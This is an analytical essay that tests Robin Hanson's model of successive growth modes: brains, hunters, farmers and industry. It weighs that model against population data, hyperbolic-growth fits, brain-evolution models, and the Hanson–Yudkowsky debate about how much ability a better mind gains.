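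There is good evidence for large regional swings in population. Fernández-López de Pablo, Gutiérrez-Roig and colleagues (2019), in *Palaeodemographic modelling supports a population bottleneck during the Pleistocene-Holocene transition in Iberia*, used the number of radiocarbon-dated remains from each period as a guide to population. They found exponential growth as the climate warmed near the end of the last ice age, and then a bottleneck. Hawks and colleagues also cite evidence that people largely abandoned central and western Europe several times during the Late Pleistocene. Swings in one region can cancel out in the world total, but only if other regions did not decline at the same time.

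### Growth in capacity

Hanson reconciles the hunting mode with irregular population growth by saying that the mode concerns the capacity to support people, not the number alive. In the Overcoming Bias post *Testing My Growth Model*, he expects capacity to have grown fairly smoothly "even if rare disasters temporarily disrupted the use of that capacity". If an epidemic kills half the people in a valley, the valley and the survivors' skills can still support as many people as before, and the population recovers.

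The fast growth behind the paradox makes this defence more plausible. A population that can double every 120 years recovers from a 90% loss in about 400 years, which is short compared with the hunting era. If such disasters are rare, population stays close to capacity. But crashes would have to be frequent to explain the paradox by themselves, so Hanson needs food or territory to have limited population most of the time.

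The defence can also be tested against recovery times, because idle capacity can explain a low population for centuries but not for 117,000 years. If Hu and colleagues' bottleneck were real and affected all hominins, capacity would have to have collapsed, interrupting the hunting mode halfway through. The case against that bottleneck therefore defends Hanson's account against its most serious counterexample, but it is not evidence that growth was smooth.

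A positive test needs a measure of capacity that does not come from population, so Hanson looked for one in archaeology. Many researchers had argued that modern human behaviour appeared suddenly about 50,000 years ago, in a "creative explosion" visible in Europe. That would not fit Hanson's revised model, which predicts smooth acceleration from about 100,000 years ago. In 2000, the anthropologists Sally McBrearty and Alison Brooks argued that there had been no such revolution and that modern behaviour had roots in Africa going back some 300,000 years. The post also cites two later findings. Researchers studying South African stone tools concluded that hunters had made stone-tipped spears 200,000 years earlier than previously thought, and a 20,000-year-old settlement in Jordan contained many objects typical of much later villages.

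These finds weaken the case for a revolution, but they support Hanson's model less than he suggests. He stated the prediction in the same post as the evidence for it, so the evidence was not a blind test. The case for a revolution had also rested largely on art and burials, and older spear points are not evidence about either. The report he quotes also says the early finds may show what prehistoric people had been capable of all along. That would explain a gradual record without any growth in ability, and we still would not know whether economic capacity was growing.

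The early African finds also show less accumulation than a growth curve would suggest. By 2000 archaeologists knew of blades more than 250,000 years old in Kenya and barbed bone points about 80,000 years old in central Africa. Hawks and colleagues observed that each such innovation was short-lived and local. They took the variety as a sign of larger populations, but techniques that disappeared added nothing to later capacity.

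Others still see a distinct change near the end of the hunting era. Western Washington University's *World Population* dates the first period of exponential growth in human numbers to the expansion out of Africa about 60,000 years ago, and attributes it to new hunting technology and empty territory. Growth in Deevey's series also speeds up late in the era. The estimates Hanson discarded in 2000 therefore fit his later prediction of a slow acceleration better than the ones he replaced them with.

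The maximum distance over which people carried stone is the nearest thing to an independent measure of capacity over the whole era. It doubled roughly every 300,000 years, which is not far from the population's doubling time, but one exceptional find can change the maximum.

Radiocarbon dating gives much better evidence, but only for about the last 50,000 years. In that time, a hunting population that steadily doubled every 224,000 years would have grown by just 17%. A climate swing could easily hide such a small rise, so counts of dated remains can't confirm that doubling time. They could test Hanson's later prediction, because growth that had been accelerating since 100,000 years ago should have increased the population by well over 17% before farming began.

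## Whether the doubling times shrink in a regular way

The fossil brains and the population estimates each give an average doubling time, but neither can show that growth was steady. We can use these averages to check whether growth sped up by a similar factor each time. The table takes its row for the universe from the 2004 essay that Finney reproduced, and its other rows from Hanson's preferred model.

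| Mode | What grows | Start | Doubling time | Jump factor | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universe | Distance between galaxies | 14 billion years ago | 10 billion years | none | about 1 |
| Animal brains | Size of the largest brain | 550 million years ago | 34 million years | about 300 | about 16 |
| Hunters | World product, inferred from population | 2 million years ago | 224,000 years | about 150 | 8.9 |
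| Farmers | World product, mostly inferred from population | 4856 B.C. | 909 years | about 250 | 7.6 |
| Industry (model) | World product | A.D. 2020 | 6.3 years | about 144 | more than 9 |
| Industry (observed) | World product | about 250 years ago | about 15 years | about 60 | more than 9 |

The largest jump is about twice the smallest using the model's figure for industry, and almost five times the smallest using the observed figure. Growth clearly became much faster at every step, but it is an open question whether the jumps are similar in size for a reason.

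### The industrial doubling time since 2000

An economy that doubles every 6.3 years grows by 11.6% a year. Hanson's model reaches that pace only after a long transition, so it should be judged by the growth it predicts for the present. His formula gives 5.1% a year for 2000 and 5.9% for 2026. If the model is right, growth should already be well above its twentieth-century level and rising.

World product doubled between 2000 and 2019, growing 3.7% a year. Figures from the International Monetary Fund (IMF) show no acceleration since then. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook, October 2025* (2025) put growth at 3.3% in 2024. The IMF's July 2026 figures, as listed by the Australian Industry Group (2026), are 3.5% for 2025, 3.0% for 2026 and 3.4% for 2027. In April, the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) had forecast 3.1% for 2026 and 3.2% for 2027. The July figures average 3.3%, and at that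 rate the economy doubles every 21 years.

Total growth also falls well short of Hanson's formula, which implies that the world economy should be four times as large in 2026 as in 2000. Even if output had grown by 3.5% in every year since 2019, it would be only about two and a half times as large. Part of the difference comes from De Long's adjustment for better products, which adds about 0.7% a year to growth. Continuing that adjustment to 2026 raises this to about three times.

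The takeover date is the least reliable part of the model. If we move it to 2060, as in the version refitted to data up to 1900, and keep the other values, the formula still predicts 4.7% growth for 2026. A much later acceleration remains possible. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook Update, July 2026* (2026) reports that AI-driven demand is helping the countries that supply the technology, but its growth forecasts are no higher than the average for 2000 to 2019.

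The 6.3-year figure comes from a curve fitted to past data, and so far it has not matched the quarter-century of data since. The observed doubling time is shorter than farming's by a factor of about 60 using Hanson's 15 years, or about 43 using the current 21.

Growth in the industrial era may not be exponential. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) reports strong evidence, across countries and periods, that total factor productivity rises by a roughly constant amount each year, not by a constant percentage. Total factor productivity is the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain. If it starts at 1 and gains 0.02 a year, the first doubling takes 50 years and the second takes 100. World product also depends on population and capital, so this finding alone does not determine how it grows. But the finding removes the usual reason for expecting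 a constant doubling time, and it does not support one that is still shrinking towards six years.

### Comparing unlike quantities

The jumps at the top of the table have a different problem, because they divide the doubling time of one kind of thing by the doubling time of another. Suppose a quantity X doubles every T years:

X(t) = X(0) × 2^(t/T)

Raising both sides to the power p gives

X(t)^p = X(0)^p × 2^(p × t/T)

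so X^p doubles every T/p years. If the side of a cube doubles every 30 years, its volume doubles every 10. Both figures describe the same cube, and neither is more correct.

For the distance between galaxies, p = 3 turns length into volume. The volume of a region of the universe doubles every 3.3 billion years, so the jump to brains, the first in the table, falls from about 300 to about 100. This choice is also more consistent, because Hanson uses a mass for brains, which is proportional to volume, but a length for galaxies. Measuring both as volumes or both as lengths gives a jump of 98, so two thirds of the original jump comes from comparing a length with a volume.

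No single power of brain mass is the natural one to use. If what matters about a brain is its mass raised to some power p, the jump from the universe to brains is multiplied by p and the jump from brains to hunters is divided by p. The next table keeps Hanson's treatment of galaxies and varies only p for brains.

| Power of brain mass | Doubling time | Jump from the universe | Jump to hunters | Doublings |
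|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 (the width of the brain) | 102 million years | 98 | 455 | 5 |
| 2/3 (its surface area) | 51 million years | 196 | 228 | 11 |
| 1 (Hanson's choice) | 34 million years | 294 | 152 | 16 |
| 2 (the square of its mass) | 17 million years | 588 | 76 | 32 |

Measuring brains by surface area instead of mass makes the two jumps more alike, but that is no reason to prefer surface area. The value of a brain also need not follow any power of its mass. If ability rose by a fixed amount with each doubling of mass, steady exponential growth in brain mass would produce only linear growth in ability, which has no fixed doubling time to put in the table.

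An exponent of one is easier to defend for an economy than for brains. Two identical villages produce twice as much as one, so adding up their output makes sense. Two one-kilogram brains cannot do everything that one two-kilogram brain can, or vice versa, and we cannot tell from the fossil record how many smaller brains are equivalent to a larger one. In his table, Hanson in effect counts one doubling of the largest brain as equal to one doubling of world product.

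The jumps between the human modes don't have this problem. All three modes track world product, and raising it to a power would divide their doubling times by the same number, leaving the ratios unchanged. The choice of units affects only the jumps to brains and hunters, though all the jumps depend on the data.

### Other choices behind the rows

Hanson could also have tracked other quantities without changing any exponents. Russell's two trends offer three candidates for the animal row. The mass of the largest animal doubles every 70 million years, so the doubling time shrinks by a factor of about 140 from the universe to animals and 310 from animals to hunters. Relative brain size doubles every 50 million years, which gives factors of 200 and 220. Hanson's combination of the two gives 300 and 150, although the animal it describes never existed. All of these factors are large, so the choice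 does not affect the general picture, but it does affect any claim that the factors are nearly constant.

The human rows depend on a similar choice, because world product combines population with output per person. If we measured population alone, the industrial jump would be much smaller. According to Coefficient Giving, world population growth peaked in 1968 at 2.1% a year, a doubling time of 33 years, and the rate had halved by 2020. The jump from farming would then be a factor of 27 at the peak and about 13 in 2020. If we measured output per person instead, hunting and farming would hardly count as growth. World product is a reasonable choice for an economist, but the human sequence depends on that choice.

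The number of doublings in each mode depends on its start date, and only the dates for farming and industry come from Hanson's fit. A reader of Overcoming Bias objected that farming began 10,000 to 15,000 years ago, and that writing would better match a growth spurt between 4000 and 5000 B.C. But Hanson's date for farming, 4856 B.C., is when the farming sector equalled hunting in size, so farming could have begun much earlier. At a doubling time of 909 years, the sector would have been about a fiftieth as large in 10,000 B.C. as it was in 4856 B.C.

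For industry, the two dates give very different counts. World product has doubled more than nine times because of industry, which is in line with the other modes. But if we count only from when industry became the larger contribution, as Hanson does for one of his alternative forecasts, the mode began in 2020 and has barely completed one doubling.

The jumps look more regular partly because the series leaves out life before animals, for which Hanson had no growth rate. The doubling time falls by a factor of about 300 between the universe and brain rows, and any row between them would split that fall into two smaller jumps. Suppose early life had its own mode, from four billion years ago to the Cambrian, and went through 7 to 16 doublings, like the other modes. Its doubling time would be between about 220 and 490 million years. The jump from the universe to early life would be between 20 and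 46, and the jump from early life to brains between 6 and 14. Whatever doubling time early life had, the two jumps could not both be larger than 17, so a series that included it could not have hundredfold jumps throughout. Giving hominin brains their own row would split the next jump in the same way.

A more basic problem with the hunting row is that it relies on an estimate that appears to be wrong. The middle of Hanson's three early points is Weiss's estimate of half a million people. Roodman checked it and found that Weiss's paper gives an inhabited area of 34.5 million square kilometres and a density of 0.28 people per square kilometre, which imply about 9.7 million people. When Roodman wrote to him, Weiss readily accepted that the paper probably contained a mistake.

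It is not clear which number is wrong. If the area and density are right, population doubled every 126,000 years until 750,000 B.C. and then fell by more than half before farming began. If the density is misprinted, Weiss may still have meant half a million. In either case, the average doubling time from the first point to the last is about 230,000 years, so the jumps between modes remain. But the middle point was the only evidence in Hanson's data that growth between the first and last points was steady.

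Another reader of Overcoming Bias wondered whether anyone had estimated early world product independently of the exponential curves that Hanson fits to it. The worry is justified for the hunting era, because the figure of 10,000 founders was an input to an exponential equation.

### Why the regularities come together

Hanson points to two regularities: each mode grows one or two hundred times faster than the last, and each lasts for a similar number of doublings. He uses them to explain a third, the crowding of important events towards the present. The three are linked by simple arithmetic:

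duration = number of doublings × doubling time

Dividing this equation for one mode by the same equation for the next gives

jump factor = (ratio of durations) × (doublings in the new mode / doublings in the old mode)

If the modes have equal numbers of doublings, the jump factor is the ratio of their durations. Any two of the regularities determine the third.

The animal, hunting, farming and industrial eras started about 550 million, 2 million, 10,000 and 250 years ago. Dividing each of these figures by the next gives 275, 200 and 40. The ratios of the eras' durations are almost the same (275, 204 and 39) because each era lasted much longer than everything after it. The jump factors in the table are about 150, 250 and 60, so we can predict every jump to within a factor of two from the dates alone, without measuring brains or populations.

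The number of doublings corrects the prediction only slightly, because it is a logarithm. Farming multiplied world product by about 200, which is 7.6 doublings, and the largest brain grew about 65,000-fold, which is 16. The second growth factor is more than 300 times the first but takes only about twice as many doublings. If the hunting population had grown by ten times as much as Hanson thinks, its doublings would rise from about 9 to 12 and the jump from brains would rise from about 150 to 210, so even large errors in the early data would leave the jumps much the same.

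This makes the brain row less informative than it appears. Choosing the Cambrian and two million years ago as boundaries largely determines that the jump will be between one and three hundred, provided the quantity in the row grew by any large amount. We still need to explain why the boundaries fall where they do.

The spacing may be real. On Hanson's account, each mode had to reach its enabling scale before the next could start, and if that took a similar number of doublings each time, faster modes would be proportionally shorter. Alternatively, people may divide the past more finely as it gets closer to them. Hanson raised this worry in the 2004 essay, asking whether we overrate recent events because they are about us, and answered that most of his events separate distinct growth modes. This is a good answer for farming and industry, because he dated those transitions by fitting them to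 a data series, but not for the animal and hunting eras, because no comparable fit located their starts.

### Continuous acceleration

The same record can be read without any modes. Cold Takes observes that fast modern growth could come either from a new mode or from acceleration that never stopped. In the simplest version of the second view, the growth rate depends on the level y:

growth rate = s × y^B

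Here s is a constant and B measures how strongly growth responds to size. At B = 0, growth is exponential. At any B above zero, the curve is hyperbolic, and y becomes infinite at some finite date:

y = (s × B × (time left))^(−1/B)

Each time y doubles, the time left shrinks by a factor of 2^B. At B = 1, each doubling takes half the remaining time, so if the first takes a million years, the next takes half a million and the one after that takes a quarter of a million.

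Cutting such a curve into pieces always yields a series of shrinking doubling times, since y is larger in each piece than in the one before. If the pieces contain n doublings each, the average doubling time falls by the same factor from every piece to the next:

jump factor = 2^(n × B)

With B = 1 and eight doublings per piece, that factor is 256. The table shows a single hyperbola, divided so that one piece begins two million years before the curve reaches infinity.

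| Time left at the start of the piece | Average doubling time | Closest row in Hanson's table |
|---|---|---|
| 512 million years | 64 million years | Animal brains, 34 million years |
| 2 million years | 249,000 years | Hunters, 224,000 years |
| 7,800 years | 973 years | Farmers, 909 years |
| 31 years | 3.8 years | Industry, 6.3 years |

The curve contains no modes or transitions, yet it reproduces Hanson's table surprisingly well. The start date and the number of doublings come from his table, so the match in the hunting row was guaranteed, but the matches in the other rows follow from the formula. Nobody has seen growth as fast as the last row's, which is also the problem with the 6.3-year figure. Equal jumps and equal numbers of doublings are therefore not evidence for separate modes.

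The match depends on B. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* reports that growth rates in De Long's data range over five orders of magnitude, and estimates that doubling the size of the world economy multiplies the absolute amount of growth by 2^1.5 to 2^1.75. That corresponds to a B of 0.5 to 0.75, and to jumps of 16 to 64 for pieces of eight doublings. Roodman's preferred estimate of 0.55 gives a jump of 21, and Kremer's estimate for population, 1.22, gives almost 900. The long-run data support acceleration under any of these values, but they do not show that the jump should be one or two hundred.

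The two readings differ most in their predictions within an era. In the second row of the table, doubling times shrink from a million years for the first doubling to 7,800 for the eighth, while every doubling in Hanson's hunting mode takes 224,000 years. A few good population estimates from the middle of the era would be enough to choose between them. The simplest hyperbola, with B = 1, reaches only about 27,000 people by 750,000 B.C. if it starts from 10,000 two million years ago. Both Deevey's and Weiss's figures are well above that, so this hyperbola doesn't fit them if the starting population is right. But the 10,000 was an assumption, and the doubling times in Deevey's own series shrink towards the present.

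Russell's record levels of relative brain size rose fastest in the recent past. This gives some support to hyperbolic growth, but a trend can speed up without following a hyperbola.

Hanson's formal comparison of the two readings covers only world product. The average error is 1.8% for four exponentials and 10% for the best hyperbola. Some of the exponentials' advantage comes from flexibility, because four exponentials have eight adjustable numbers and a simple hyperbola has at most three. A participant in the discussion *Does economic history point toward a singularity* argued that the fit of the best set of three exponentials isn't enough to judge them by. Each extra number could have taken many other values, so any particular set was less probable to begin with. Hanson also reports that his main errors come from fluctuations lasting 500 to 1,500 years. Neighbouring errors are therefore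 correlated, and the 54 data points carry less information than 54 independent ones would.

The comparison provides very little evidence about growth before 10,000 B.C., because 52 of its 54 points date from then or later and dominate the average error. A hyperbola that misses the Industrial Revolution will score badly even if it fits the Stone Age well. The comparison could not have included brain measurements, because the formula makes a quantity's growth depend on its own level, and brain size and world product have no common scale. A continuous curve from the Cambrian to the present therefore has the same units problem as Hanson's jumps.

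Roodman's more flexible model also works poorly on the earliest data. He fitted it to a series that starts in 1 million B.C. with Deevey's figures, and then ran it forward from the beginning. In 98% of cases, the simulated economy never took off. In his preferred version, which starts in 10,000 B.C., takeoff is almost certain. Roodman suggests that it may be too much to expect one set of values to hold both before and after the evolution of language, which he dates to 40,000 to 50,000 years ago. This gives some support to the idea of a break in prehistory, though Hanson's table has none at that date.

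Within recorded history, the evidence for distinct episodes is better. When Roodman fitted his model only to earlier data and forecast the next point, output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was each time above the 90th percentile of the forecasts. The four points since 1990 were low relative to the forecasts. Nineteenth-century growth was therefore a larger break than a smooth acceleration with random shocks would predict, and growth since then has been steadier. However, on a graph with logarithmic scales for both output and time left, his series from 10,000 B.C. runs close to a straight line, and the agricultural and industrial revolutions appear only as ripples.

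Extrapolating a hyperbola has also produced a famously bad forecast. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted one to 2,000 years of population estimates. Their curve reached infinity on 13 November 2026, but population growth started slowing in 1968.

Another participant in the same online discussion doubted that growth was hyperbolic. He thought growth before modern times was most likely messy and hard to describe, but stayed below some rough ceiling in each era. He expected the time before farming to be especially messy, because human evolution and changes in climate probably explain most of the variation in population. A reader of Overcoming Bias found irregular growth within the farming mode too. The flattest part of De Long's growth chart covers almost exactly the years from 500 B.C. to A.D. 500, a period usually remembered for the achievements of Greece and Rome. On this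 view, the average growth rate rose from era to era, but growth within an era fits neither a constant doubling time nor a smooth acceleration.

### Milestone lists and energy flow

Some authors avoid the problem of unlike quantities by counting events. The inventor Ray Kurzweil plotted milestones from the formation of our galaxy to modern science, showing for each the time until the next one. One of his charts uses a list that the forecaster Theodore Modis published in 2002 and 2003. Korotayev (2025), in *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective*, turned the gaps between Modis's milestones into a rate of events per year and found that a very simple hyperbola describes them:

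rate = 2.054 / (2029 − year)

The curve accounts for 99.9% of the variation in the rate, while an exponential, which is how Kurzweil had described the pattern, accounts for 28%. The physicist Alexander Panov independently compiled a second list, starting with the origin of life, that gives nearly the same curve with a final date of 2027.

The close fit is less impressive than it sounds. The formula means that each gap is about half the time left before 2029. If someone lists events from 8 billion, 4 billion, 2 billion and 1 billion years ago, and so on, each gap is half the time since the event that opens it, and the list fits a hyperbola exactly, whatever the events are. An author who wants a few milestones from billions of years ago, a few from millions and a few from thousands will produce roughly this spacing without intending to. The gap after an event also can't be longer than the time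 since it happened, so the two quantities on the graph are bound to shrink together.

The argument therefore depends entirely on the choice of events, which is hard to check. Korotayev could not analyse another of Kurzweil's charts because the source of its data "remains entirely obscure". He takes the agreement between Modis and Panov as a sign of a real regularity in evolution, but two authors who both know far more about the recent past would tend to agree even without one. Hanson's series is better than these lists in one respect, because each row has a growth rate that someone could measure and find wrong. Korotayev reads the late 2020s as a turning point after which the pace of change starts to slow, rather than as the date of an explosion.

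In *A Singular Universe of Many Singularities*, the astrophysicist Eric Chaisson (2012) compares everything from galaxies to machines by energy rate density, the energy that flows through each gram of a system per second. The Sun gives off an enormous amount of energy, but because it is so massive, this comes to only about 2 ergs per second per gram. A human body uses about 20,000 and a human brain about 150,000. Society as a whole uses about 500,000, counting only the mass of the people in it.

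Chaisson finds that the measure rose faster in biological evolution than in physical evolution, and faster still in human culture. By his rough values, animals went from about 3,000 to 100,000 ergs per second per gram, which is five doublings, or one every 100 million years if the rise took 500 million. Human societies went from 30,000 among hunter-gatherers 300,000 years ago to 100,000 among early farmers, 500,000 at the start of industry and 2 million in the richest countries today. These values imply doubling times of about 170,000 years for hunter-gatherers, 4,200 for farmers and 100 for industry.

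These doubling times also shrink at every step, which supports the claim of acceleration using a single unit throughout. But the jumps are about 600, 40 and 40, and the human eras contain only about two doublings each. Energy per gram ignores growth in the number of people, which accounts for nearly all the growth in Hanson's hunting and farming modes. The pattern of similar jumps and similar numbers of doublings therefore depends on the quantities Hanson chose and does not hold for energy per gram.

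Chaisson also calls the next step, the expected technological singularity, "neither more nor less significant than many other earlier singularities", using "singularities" to mean major milestones in evolution. His measure does little to support the brain row, because energy flow per gram of brain stays roughly constant among mammals while brain size varies a thousandfold. A lineage whose brains doubled in size ten times might therefore show no growth by this measure.

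## Whether larger brains led to the next growth mode

Similar jump factors are weak evidence that the growth modes belong to one series. A causal link, in which each mode made the next possible, would be better evidence. Hanson proposed such a link in the 2004 essay, in a passage that the blog Marginal Revolution reprinted in *The history of life, on a postcard*. He suggests that humans could not grow through culture until animal brains were large enough, that farming was not feasible until hunters lived densely enough, and that industry was not feasible until there were enough farmers.

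### What the enabling scale predicts

The enabling scale is the size of a single brain at the first step, the density of hunters at the second and the number of farmers at the third. Econlib (2008) quotes Hanson's general argument for expecting scale to matter in the two human links, which is that growth slows as innovators use up the easy ideas but speeds up as a larger economy lets its members explore more ideas. This argument doesn't apply to the link from brains to hunters, because an increase in the largest brain size doesn't add any explorers. For that link, Hanson's reason is that a species needs a large enough brain to pass on what it learns.

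Hanson's account predicts that no species below the threshold should grow through culture and, if brain size was the only thing missing, that a species that crosses it should start growing soon afterwards. But "soon" could mean millions of years. Hanson says that past transitions took much less than one doubling time of the old mode, which for brains is 34 million years, and even a tenth of that is longer than the whole hunting era.

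In *The Growth Groove Game*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson sets a stricter test for any proposed cause of a growth mode. The dates when the cause was common have to fit the dates of the change. For example, writing can't have started farming unless archaeologists find much older writing. If writing started industry, some threshold has to explain why it had so little effect on growth before 1800.

Hanson's account does not easily pass this test. He notes that some gatherers lived densely around rich fisheries long before farming, and that people had long traded over some distance, so density could have been decisive only above some threshold. In the same post, he prefers the explanation that domesticated plants and animals carried the innovations themselves. A better seed could open up a new territory, whereas a better shoe usually helps only a little. For industry, he points to networks of experts,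 at first in agriculture, instead of the number of farmers. He keeps the first link because he still thinks culture probably required big enough brains, but he doubts whether it also needed language or large social groups.

### Brain size and the dates of growth

If the hunting mode began two million years ago, the brain size that enabled it should be close to that of the hominins alive then. *Australopithecus africanus* averaged 461 ml. In *Human brain evolution in a Malthusian economy*, the economist Angus Chu (2024) puts *Homo habilis* at about 620 ml and *Homo ergaster* at about 800 ml.

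Sperm whales and elephants, whose brains weigh several kilograms, passed that level long before. Correcting for body size doesn't remove the exceptions. By Jerison's formula, a 180-kilogram dolphin with a 1.6-kilogram brain has an EQ of about 4, and so does a 35-kilogram hominin with a 500-gram brain. A large brain was therefore not sufficient, either in absolute terms or relative to body size.

Larger brains could still have been necessary for the next growth mode. The best candidate for a counterexample is *Homo floresiensis*, which lived on the Indonesian island of Flores until perhaps 50,000 years ago and had a brain of only about 420 ml. Archaeologists found stone tools with its remains, so it probably had some culture. However, Chu considers its small brain a likely case of island dwarfism, in which case its ancestors had larger brains and may have developed the tools. Making tools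 on one island also falls far short of sustained population growth.

Neanderthals may have been growing at the full hunting rate, even though they look like a counterexample of the opposite kind, with large brains but little growth. By Chu's midpoints, their brains were slightly larger than ours (1,475 ml compared with 1,400), and in some 390,000 years they never spread as modern humans later did. But a population that doubles every 224,000 years grows only 3.3-fold in that time, a rise archaeologists could easily miss. Neanderthals lacked the rapid expansion of modern humans near the end of the era, but Hanson's steady hunting mode doesn't include that expansion.

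In *The cultural niche* (2011), Boyd, Richerson and Henrich date that expansion across the globe to the last 60,000 years. By then, human brains had been close to their modern size for about 240,000 years. This lag counts against larger brains as the cause of the later expansion, but not against Hanson's first link, because on his dates the hunting mode was already well under way.

Larger brains can't have caused the accelerations of farming and industry either, since brains were stable or shrinking at the time. The probable decrease of about 11% in brain size doesn't necessarily mean people became less able. Chu cites estimates that average body mass fell from 76 kilograms some 36,000 to 75,000 years ago to 58 kilograms in recent times. By Jerison's formula, that fall would make the expected brain 16% smaller. But brain size follows body size less closely within a species than between species,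 so smaller bodies may explain only part of the loss.

Brains roughly tripled in size during the hunting era, while the growth rate Hanson gives for it stayed the same. If brain size affected growth continuously, population growth should have accelerated. Hanson therefore has to assume that brain size mattered only up to the threshold, and that almost all the later increase had no effect on the growth rate. Population growth does accelerate in Deevey's older estimates, but they are too uncertain to show whether the effect was continuous.

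### Thresholds, hands and culture

Most of what an animal learns is lost when it dies. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used cats as an example in a 2008 online debate, whose posts are collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). A cat learns throughout its life, but its knowledge does not accumulate from one generation to the next. Brains could therefore grow for hundreds of millions of years without starting anything like an economy.

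Hanson agrees that accumulation was the decisive change. In his 2011 post *Debating Yudkowsky*, he argues that culture brings only minor benefits until it has enough support, and large ones after that. Chimpanzees have some culture, but too little to gain the large benefits. Language made human culture more precise and easier to pass on, and free hands and wider ranges gave humans more use for it.

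Yudkowsky's *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008) describes a physical threshold of this kind. In a nuclear reactor, each splitting atom releases neutrons that can split other atoms. If each split causes 0.9994 further splits on average, the reaction dies out. The first reactor ran at 1.0006, and its neutron intensity doubled every two minutes.

Culture could work in a similar way. Suppose each skill in one generation leads on average to k skills in the next, after counting both lost skills and new inventions. After 500 generations, a population that starts with 1,000 skills would have about 7 if k is 0.99 and about 145,000 if k is 1.01. A slight improvement in memory or teaching could raise k above 1 in one species, while a similar species without it stayed below 1, with a large brain and very little culture.

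This makes Hanson's threshold plausible, but it also makes steady hunting growth harder to explain. If the number of people the land can support rises in proportion to their skills, and generations last 25 years, a doubling time of 224,000 years requires a k of 1.00008. With a k of 1.01, the population would double about every 1,700 years. Hunters would therefore have had to stay extremely close to the threshold for two million years while their brains tripled in size. Hanson says only that tendencies for growth to slow down and speed up roughly balanced during each mode.

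Whales did not follow the same path because they lack hands and live in water, so they can't make a spear or light a fire. This explanation works less well for elephants, which live on land and can handle objects with their trunks. Elephants must lack something else, such as language or teaching. Each extra condition accounts for another exception, but only one lineage has met all of them, so we can't test them separately. Adding conditions also weakens the case for giving brains the row before hunters. If hands and language were equally necessary, nothing in the enabling-scale account favours a history of brain size over a history of either.

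### Brain size and population in one model

Chu's model treats brain size and population together. It is Malthusian, meaning that population grows until food becomes scarce. Families differ only in brain size, which children inherit unchanged. A larger brain makes people better at hunting and gathering but increases the food they need to survive. Adults divide their food between their own consumption and raising children. All families share a fixed area of land, so food per head falls as the population grows.

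In one version of the model, a family's growth from one generation to the next is

growth = (γ/ρ) × [(1 + θb) × l^α × (Z/N)^(1−α) − κb²] − 1

Here b is the family's brain size, N the total population, Z the area of land and l the labour of each adult. The parameter γ is the strength of the desire for children, ρ is the amount of food a child requires, and α measures how much output depends on labour rather than land. A brain of a given size produces more food when θ is higher and needs more food when κ is higher.

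The fastest-growing family eventually makes up almost the entire population, so average brain size can rise even though no family's brain changes. Because the cost in this version rises with the square of brain size, the family that wins has an intermediate size:

b* = −1/θ + √(1/θ² + ρ/(γκ))

Stone tools and fire raise θ because only a species with a large enough brain can use them, and a higher θ raises the best brain size. Chu also considers a version in which the burden of a brain rises in proportion to its size. In that version, the largest available brains take over once θ exceeds γκ/ρ, so a new tool can set off brain growth that would not otherwise have started.

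A modern human brain is 2.26 times as large as that of *H. habilis*. For the best brain size to rise that much, θ has to increase between 2.5-fold and 12.5-fold, depending on a combination of parameters that Chu does not know, and in his benchmark case it increases about fourfold. He concludes that rapid improvement in hunting and gathering drove the growth of human brains. But the calculation assumes that each species had the best brain size for its time and that only θ changed, so an increase in θ is the only explanation it could produce.

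Chu also simulated brain size over the last ten million years and reports a close match with the trend found by DeSilva and colleagues. They match partly because he chose values of θ that give the right brain size at the start, at the end and for *H. habilis*, and made θ rise faster from 2.5 million years ago. The fit is looser between the points he fitted. The formula gives about 1,220 ml for one million years ago, more than a fifth above the two African skulls of 995 ml from around that time.

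Hanson's first link runs from large brains to growth through culture. In Chu's model, better tools come first and make larger brains worthwhile, and larger brains then raise productivity further. If Chu is right, most of the brain growth in the human lineage resulted from the hunting way of life, and only the brain size needed to start using tools had to exist beforehand.

The model also connects brains to the size of the population, not to its long-run growth rate. The population stops growing at

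N* = Z × [γ(1 + θb) × l^α / (ρ + γκb²)]^(1/(1−α))

Chu does not set a value for α. If α is 0.5, his benchmark changes in brains and tools from *H. habilis* to modern humans raise this limit only 3.4-fold. Hanson's hunting population grew 400-fold, so the remaining factor of about 120 would have to come from new territory. Brains and tools could account for all the growth only if α were about 0.9. In either case, each improvement in tools raises the population once, so growth continues only if tools keep improving, and that improvement is an input to the model.

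An extension of the model, applied to Neanderthals, assumes that productivity also depends on a group's share of the population, perhaps because larger groups hold better land. The group with the highest product of initial share and brain size then wins. Neanderthal brains were only about 5% larger than ours, so a rival group that started with over 5% more people would have won. The larger-brained group could therefore have lost, but this result follows from the assumed advantage of numbers and is not evidence that Neanderthals died out for this reason.

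### Returns to better minds

Yudkowsky uses the same evolutionary history to ask how much ability a better mind gains and whether further improvements bring diminishing returns. He doesn't need Hanson's population estimates or a doubling time for brains to do this.

During the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky objected to putting brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI into a single category. He argued that choosing that category almost settles the argument in advance, and that farming "sets too low a standard" for the others. Hanson replied that his categories came from the economics of growth, where thousands of researchers had tested them over decades.

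Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, supports the objection with an argument from the economist Robert Lucas. Economists had observed a stable relation between inflation and unemployment, but it shifted when the American central bank changed its policy, because people changed their expectations. Yudkowsky thinks growth curves have the same weakness. All known technological progress came from human brains of essentially the same design, so its measured growth rate may not hold for different minds.

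Human brains are about four times as large as those of chimpanzees. Yudkowsky thinks that most of the difference in ability comes from better organization, not size. Evolution can enlarge an organ quickly, he argues, so if enlarging an *Australopithecus* brain had been enough to produce a human, the change would have taken much less time. He also concludes that human intelligence did not require a brain a hundred times as large.

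He next argues from the brain's energy use, which is about 20% of the body's total. Suppose a mutation lets the brain do the same work with 19%. If more thinking brought little benefit, natural selection would favour a smaller brain that did the same work with less energy. Hominin brains grew instead, so some improvements must have made additional brain more valuable. Economists call a similar effect the Jevons paradox. When lighting becomes more efficient, people may buy so much more of it that they spend more on lighting in total.

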